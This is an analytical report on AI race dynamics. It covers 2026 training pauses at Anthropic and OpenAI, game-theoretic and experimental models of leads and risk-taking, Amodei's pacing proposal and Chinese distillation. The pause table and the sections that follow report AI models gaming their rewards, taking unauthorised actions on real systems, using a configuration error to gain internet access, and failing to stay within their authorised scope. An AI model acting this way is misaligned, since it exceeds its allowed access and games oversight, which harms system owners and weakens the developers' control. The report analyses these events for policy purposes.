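Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to change its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. He accepts, though, that the company had given the impression of binding itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to find that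 a model had become dangerous, since that finding could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The new promise is weak because Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, with no set number of months, and because such a lead is rare when the top American companies are so close together. The policy supports the idea that a lead makes caution possible, but Anthropic has not promised to pause unilaterally in a close race, which is the kind companies are in now.

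### What made companies slow down in 2026

Both companies slowed down more than once in 2026, and they gave reasons each time:

| When | What the company did | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of a training run | Three days of training | The model had begun to game its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month | Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
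| April to early summer | Anthropic moved staff to security and stopped most new features | Until teams met their targets | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
| After July's disclosures | Anthropic paused cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| July and August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's possible Critical level |
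| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest training run | Longer than the two-week pause | It wanted stronger safety and security first |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Bad results in internal safety tests |

Accidents caused the clearest training pauses. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training and stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each use before allowing it again. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) independently links the pause to the attack. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training again. It resumed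 on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed accidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) connects them to the three incidents the company disclosed in July. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk environments were still pending review.

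OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra had a different cause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, the company had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. If each new version can bring the problem back, alignment is, for now, more like computer security than fire-resistant buildings, and developers will have to keep devoting resources to it.

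Anthropic's decisions in April are the best evidence that a company will slow down without an accident. They came months before the July disclosures, and the company redirected many employees at once. But its stated reasons were faults and weak defences, not a comfortable lead. Anthropic had a very strong unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, which may have made it easier to redirect staff, but the company does not claim this. It also published its account at the end of August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along. And a freeze on changes to training environments does not necessarily stop training, so it is unclear how much capability progress the company gave up.

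Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how much they are slowing down. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the two companies. Anthropic then revealed on 31 August that it had kept its riskier training environments on hold for several weeks since the incidents, so the two companies had behaved more alike than their earlier announcements suggested.

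Companies may also pause for reasons that have little to do with their position in the race. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had already lost several senior safety staff. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking whether a model is aligned to determine how long such efforts last. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

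This record weakens the claim that a tight race removes all caution. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of some of their most important work while they were close competitors. Slowing down during the same summer probably helped, since neither could use all of the other's pause to get ahead. But the pauses were much shorter than the months in Plan C, and the companies continued other work throughout. No company has had a lead of a year, so nobody knows whether one that did would spend six months of it on safety or use it to get further ahead.

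### Developers who would spend almost nothing

A comfortable lead does not help if the leader does not care about the danger. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes such a company in *Ten people on the inside*. Ten of its employees worry seriously about misaligned AI, and he sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Their colleagues tolerate them as long as they do not get in the way, so they can use only safety measures that need few resources and make nobody else's work harder. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that a clear leader would be this careless, and very likely that at least some of several similarly strong companies would be.

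His scenario is hypothetical, and some readers found it too optimistic. One commenter estimated that the ten employees would probably get 0.3% of the compute, and said that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected. Even a 3% share would be small. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the models being monitored, so it would use the full 3% once those models took up 15% of the company's compute.

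Shlegeris still thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, especially with help from outside. He suggests that if the leader is careless, responsible companies further behind should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader can adopt. They would need models good enough to do the research on, but not a lead.

This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for not promising to stop alone. Anthropic expects a company that falls behind to lose its ability to do safety research. Greenblatt and his co-author consider having a responsible leader stop improving its models, let others overtake it, and give them its safety findings. They concede that the others might not use the findings, but warn that this objection is convenient for a company that wants to stay in front. They doubt that any company will try this, because they expect chief executives to insist on staying ahead.

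## What do models and experiments say about leads and risk-taking?

Formal models support the idea that a lead lets the leader be more cautious, but only under certain conditions. In the best-known model, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows and less careful as the competitors become more hostile. Later models reach different conclusions, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the follower can do and how it will respond. There is little experimental evidence on the question.

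### How careful a leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later authors usually cite. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

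Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower has two options:

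- It can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so this option is worth about *s* − *d*.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better for the follower if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, the highest level of safety that does not tempt the follower to overtake it. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Some examples:

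| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead, because only the ratio between them matters. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80%, and either change lowers it to 60%. A policy that doubles the lead but also doubles enmity leaves the risk unchanged.

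A lead of 1 in this model equals the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. If total safety takes ten months longer than no safety, a lead of 0.2 is two months, about what the leading American company tends to have over the next one, and a lead of 0.6 is six months, roughly the American lead over China. At maximum enmity, the company would run an 80% risk and the country a 40% risk. If enmity were only 0.2, even the company's lead would be large enough for total safety.

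The ten-month figure and the straight-line relationship between precautions and risk are both invented. If the quickest precautions removed most of the danger, a small lead would reduce risk much more than the formula implies. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the percentages.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. In one version, each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. In another, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. This could happen in practice, since a company can know exactly how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the remaining problems are.

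The overall risk also depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, the teams' abilities usually differ by so much that dropping precautions is unlikely to change the winner. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
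|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Cutting a given precaution then improves a team's chances only slightly, but the same cut may decide the race if the team knows that a rival is right behind it. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on *μ*, as the second and third rows show.

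More teams usually mean more risk, because the best team is likely to have a closer rival. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability. In that case, the teams that take big risks are those with low capability, and a larger field makes such a team less likely to win. This lowers the risk only slightly, from about 5% with two teams to 4% with five when *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4.

### When a follower gambles

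In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model, a wider lead never increases the risk, because the more capable team always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops both assumptions. Two states compete to use a dangerous new technology, such as an AI weapon. Either can try to use it at any time, even while behind, and an attempt can bring victory, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both. States learn over time, so a follower can catch up. A state that knows more can achieve the same performance with less risk.

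A follower that expects to lose may then prefer to gamble. In a simplified, one-round version of the model, each state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, −*e* for losing and 0 for winning, where *e* is the level of enmity. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits, while an attempt with its immature technology has a 20% chance of victory, a 10% chance of disaster and a 70% chance of losing. With an enmity of 0.6, waiting gives it a payoff of −0.6. Trying gives it an expected payoff of −0.52 (−0.1 from the risk of disaster and −0.42 from the chance of losing), so it tries. With an enmity of 0.2, waiting gives −0.2 and trying gives −0.24, so it waits.

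The follower also waits if its technology is too weak. If its chance of victory were 2% instead of 20%, its expected loss from trying would be about 0.63 at an enmity of 0.6, slightly more than from waiting. The danger therefore comes from a follower that is both hostile and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. If such a follower catches up, it may become more careful, because it can use a version of the technology that it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous follower to a runner who is just close enough to win by cutting a corner. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level can hope to win without cheating.

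In this model, a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity and the effectiveness of the follower's technology are both high. When either is somewhat lower, a tie is riskier, because the follower holds back until it has caught up. If both are low enough, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk. The leader may also act sooner when it expects the follower to gamble, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. The authors liken this to the incentive for a preventive attack.

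Whether the American lead over China is more dangerous than a tie depends on what each government believes about losing. If Chinese leaders took Aschenbrenner's argument at face value, they would expect an American victory to leave them permanently at the mercy of the United States, which implies high enmity. China is also a capable follower, six or seven months behind, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower is capable.

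We cannot use the model to estimate how large a gap would make China give up, because it has only three levels of knowledge. Stafford and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether to widen or narrow a real gap. In their main model, lower enmity never increases the minimum risk, whereas a narrower gap can raise or lower it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a separate model in which the leader can trade technology for the follower's restraint.

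### Whether a greater danger stops the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that competitors will not stop racing, however bad the potential disaster is. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but the deployment may cause a catastrophe that ruins both.

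A simplified example shows why the size of a catastrophe does not affect a player's choice if its rival will deploy whenever it waits. Suppose that deploying first is worth 10 if all goes well, coming second is worth nothing, and whoever deploys first has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100 to each player. A player that deploys first can expect −45 (half of 10, minus half of 100). If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −50, so deploying is better by 5. If the catastrophe were worth −1,000 to each player, the results would be −495 and −500. The difference is still 5 because the risk of catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys. Both players would be far better off if neither deployed.

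In what Tan calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan proposes two remedies that could work together. Sharing the prize makes second place more attractive. Making the player that deploys liable adds a cost that the other player does not pay, so it does not cancel out. With two players, the liability has to equal twice the damage that each suffers. Nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but Tan expects it to deter the same careless deployments that cause smaller disasters.

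The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If waiting made the rival wait too, the waiting player could expect 0 in the example, which it would prefer to −45. Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival is speeding up by default.

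Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into real systems, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But the pauses lasted weeks, and neither company left the race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model in which a lead has a special value. Two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change their speed at any time. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the most capable AI stays below the threshold. Once that AI passes it, the risk of disaster depends on how far above the threshold it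 is, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

In this model, only the most capable AI creates danger, so the leader alone controls the risk until the follower catches up. If the leader pauses, the threshold rises towards the leader and the risk falls, even if the follower keeps racing. In Tan's example, by contrast, stopping alone achieves nothing. This difference is why the two models disagree about whether greater danger makes competitors more careful.

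The leader's best plan may be to race to a chosen distance above the threshold, taking some risk in exchange for profit, and then wait. If the threshold catches up first, the leader resumes. If the follower catches up first, the two slow down together. Once the companies are level, they wait for the threshold if they are still above it, and then advance no faster than it does. By then the leader has given up its entire lead, which it accepts because it expects the follower to slow down too. If the threshold starts too far below the leader, waiting takes too long, and the leader never stops.

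Whether such a plan is stable depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single hazard rate and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both companies race. Even an agreement to go slowly would fail, because each could earn more by racing forever.
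- Between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)*α*, the companies may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, holding back is stable and unlimited racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard rate is 0.9, both companies would be better off holding back. But in one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Each company may therefore race only because it expects the other to. If safety research were faster, with *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and holding back would be stable at a much lower hazard rate.

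Secrecy makes it harder for companies to hold back. In an extended version of the theoretical model, a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys its new AI system, so a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, holding back is stable only if this delay is short enough, at least when the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. American companies keep some of their best AI systems private for months, but nobody has measured how long a delay would make holding back unstable.

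In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh found the reverse, because their later model has different timing. In the first model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win. In the second, teams can respond to each other, so they can use it to catch cheating. Governments that want to use leads to slow down together will probably need to make repeated decisions, as in the second model, and have some way to check on each other.

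The model's weakest point is its assumption that the threshold rises at a steady rate, no matter how much the companies spend on safety, and that both companies can see it. No company in 2026 could say how much capability was safe, and OpenAI and Anthropic both found serious problems only after their models had caused them. The authors have companies in mind but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

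### How much the prize for coming first matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies, using a numerical model of a race between three equal companies. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three.

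A common rule in this model sets the same research share for every company and maximises their joint profit. It ignores losses to everyone else, so the ideal speed for society could be different. The main results are:

| Case | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
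| Three companies under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, when speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Companies have reason to go faster than a common rule would allow, because a company that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger and falls behind in the contest for the prize. Competing companies will therefore accept another month of delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

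At the racing speed, an extra month for all three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, and twelve extra months would lower it to 47%. Greenblatt's plans could not provide estimates like these.

In this model, even a modest reward for speed causes a race. If three companies are level, each has a 33% chance of winning the prize. A two-month lead over two equal rivals raises a company's chance to only 37%, while a one-year lead raises it to 55%. If arriving first mattered half as much, the takeoff would last 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

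Gan's figures of 18 months and a 75% risk for racing companies are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. The comparison between racing and coordination depends on these assumptions. If the full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest could make racing companies spend that share on research.

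The share of the danger that comes from the contest is also uncertain. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If each company is first made to count all of the danger it creates, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the difference. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest is important in all these cases, but its exact share depends mostly on which change is made first.

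The effect of the number of companies also depends on whether the total danger at a given speed stays the same as companies are added. The table assumes that it does and divides that total among the companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, an additional competitor can make the others slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five companies.

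The model is also unusual in that openness helps. If every company immediately published its capability discoveries, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Why safer technology can lead to more risk-taking

If a technology becomes safer, competitors may use it more recklessly, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In Gan's model, a 25% improvement in the productivity of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%. Gan expects a similar effect from the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so its audits could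 reduce the risk of a given model without slowing the race.

The effect is sometimes strong enough to cancel the whole benefit. In an example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can too. A safety improvement that cuts the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk, because two states that had been holding back would start using the technology. A large enough improvement would make them safer again.

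Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research favours restraint, mainly because they measure safety as a moving threshold. When the threshold rises quickly, companies can make almost as much progress below it as above it, so they gain little by racing. The other two models have no such safe path, and better safety makes it less risky to go fast. Safety research may therefore do more good if it comes with an agreed limit on capability than if companies can use the improvement to go faster.

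### How people behaved in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with another to develop a technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, provided funding for Han's work.

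In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 bonus, and tied players split it.

Choosing Unsafe put the winner, but not the losers, at risk of losing all earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing them, depending on the group. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time, the chance was half as large.

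Neither of the authors' two main preregistered predictions came true. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but after the first round players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant relationship. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the authors added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups.

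The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. In one version, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, provided both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant without each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

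The effect of a lead also seems to depend on how the player got it. In the version with the significant result, the effect reversed if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe. In that case, each extra step of lead was associated with about 19% higher odds of the player choosing Unsafe again. A lead may make players more careful only if they were already careful.

Players reacted more clearly to what their opponent had just done. In the same version, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, and about 2.3 times as high in the simpler analyses. At odds 1.8 times as high, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. Even this result was not quite significant in the preregistered type of analysis (p = 0.057).

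None of this proves that one player's move caused the other's, since each choice also depended on everything that had happened before. The experiment had no group without a competitor, so it could not measure the effect of competition itself. The players were also individuals playing for a few pounds in races that averaged between nine and ten rounds, while a real AI company answers to a board, investors and regulators.

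In the formal models, a disaster hurts everyone, including a careful competitor. The experiment differs from them most in that recklessness could hurt only the player who chose it, and only if that player won or tied. It therefore cannot settle whether Tan is right that a shared catastrophe fails to deter recklessness. But the players tended to copy each other, which fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a competitor will respond to restraint than with Tan's assumption that it will race regardless.

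## How far can a leader slow down before it is overtaken?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that the leading AI companies deliberately slow down, but said that American companies cannot safely slow down by more than their lead over China. If the usual estimate of that lead is right, they could delay the frontier by about 6.5 months. The real limit may be twice that, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would probably slow China too.

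### Amodei's proposal

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. He writes that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This process, *recursive self-improvement*, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face in July. He worries that in six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly but was more capable could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

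He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying such behavior in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

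His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
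3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

The evaluators would let companies check each other's promises, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves. The slowdown begins with the second step. Because China would not be part of it, the American lead limits how far American companies can slow down. In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. A joint slowdown would benefit Anthropic commercially by protecting its position near the front.

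### How long a slowdown can last

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and moves at speed *v*, while the follower moves at speed *w*, where 1 is the present full speed of American progress. The follower gains *w* − *v* months of progress every month, so it catches up after *L*/(*w* − *v*) months. By then, the frontier is (1 − *v*) × *L*/(*w* − *v*) months behind where it would have been at full speed.

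With a lead of 6.5 months, a leader at half speed and a follower at full speed, the follower draws level after 13 months (6.5 ÷ 0.5). The leader has made 6.5 months of progress in that time, so it has delayed the frontier by 6.5 months. The speeds below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast either country would go in a real slowdown:

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Follower draws level after | Delay to the frontier |
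|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 26 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 26 months | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 65 months | 32.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | No limit |

If the follower keeps going at full speed, the leader can delay its progress by no more than its lead before it is overtaken. Slowing down more gently only spreads the same delay over a longer time. Amodei's limit is therefore correct if China does not slow down at all. If China does slow down, the delay can be much longer than the lead.

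A lead of 6.5 months is too short for the one- or two-year delay Amodei hopes for unless something else changes. With the United States at half speed, China would have to slow to about 77% of full speed to allow a one-year delay, and to about 64% to allow two years. Without that, the United States would need a larger lead at the start or China's agreement to slow down. Amodei wants a larger lead as well as a slower pace, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he thinks chip restrictions and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

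In these calculations, the leader also uses up its whole lead. A government that wanted to stay at least three months ahead could run at half speed for only seven months, which would delay the frontier by 3.5 months.

### How much of China's progress depends on America's

Chinese companies may be unable to keep up their present speed if American companies slow down. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who is *drafting*, or riding close behind another to face less wind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

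The best-documented kind of drafting is *distillation*, which Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described to a Senate committee as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. She cited a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. By September, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. Anthropic decides which accounts to count, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that the company wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. But OpenAI, Google and American government agencies have reported similar activity.

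Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it can give a follower some of the leader's skills without repeating the trial and error that produced them. That trial and error takes place in reinforcement learning and related methods, which now use more than half of American companies' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works for small models, but not how much it adds to a model already near the frontier.

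The Institute for Progress estimates that copying cuts America's lead over China by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. That is half of the 13-month lead that America's 16 to 1 compute advantage should produce by itself. The institute based its estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. ChinaTalk itself estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

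The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends on how many months of lead a given amount of compute produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, while the institute's estimate implies about 11 months. If Astral Codex Ten's conversion were right, a 16 to 1 advantage would produce a lead of 14 to 29 months. The observed lead is only 6.5 months, so drafting would have to be worth eight to 22 months to account for the difference.

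Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that repeated distillation explains this better than independent invention does. The steady gap is weak evidence of distillation, though, because China could also stay a constant distance behind without copying anything if both countries' compute grew at the same rate.

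Distillation is also only one way of drafting. Followers can wait until specialised training data become cheap, use methods that a leader has already shown to work, or steal secrets. Sometimes they only need to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Because followers have these other methods, ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

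Some of the best evidence that Chinese AI companies depend on the leader comes from their own executives, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate that dependence. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. Another report instead attributed the ban to a wish to avoid angering the White House. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower without more original work.

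### What this implies for the follower's speed

These estimates make a Chinese speed of 0.75 plausible. Suppose that China would be 13 months behind on its own work alone, that copying halves the gap to 6.5 months, and that copying stops helping once there is nothing ahead to copy. If America slowed to half speed, China would have to close the full 13 months through its own work to draw level, which would take 26 months at full speed. Over that time its models would advance by 19.5 months (the 6.5-month gap plus 13 months of American progress), an average speed of 0.75.

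If the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down later, as they approached the frontier. At first, they would still have months of recent American progress to absorb, so they might continue at nearly full speed. A government could therefore see the gap shrink quickly for several months and wrongly conclude that China would soon be in front.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that China gains permanently from each generation of American models its developers distil. It notes that MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, already claims to have used its M2.7 model to help with that model's own training. If distilled models can do useful research, China will keep some of its momentum even when it has fewer new American outputs to learn from.

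American companies are already trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' detailed reasoning and look for suspicious requests. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentive to copy. Companies also can't hide everything, because customers who use a model to write software have to see the code it writes and many of its actions. Tom's Hardware reports that the loss of distillation and rented chips could widen the gap to nine months. If the United States then slowed to half speed and China didn't slow, the American lead would last 18 months instead of 13.

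A successful ban on copying would make the lead larger, but it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress. Once Chinese companies had learned to do without American models, an American slowdown would do little to slow them.

### Limiting compute or delaying releases

A government can slow down in two main ways, which affect the race differently. It can restrict what goes into AI development, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate research. It can also let companies keep building but make them wait longer before releasing new models.

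ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute to shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of American compute for development would shorten the lead by a little over three months. After accounting for Chinese copying, American companies would still be about three months ahead if they gave up half of that compute, and level if they gave up three-quarters. The lead would shrink once, rather than steadily as in the overtaking formula, because the United States would keep buying more chips and using the same share of them.

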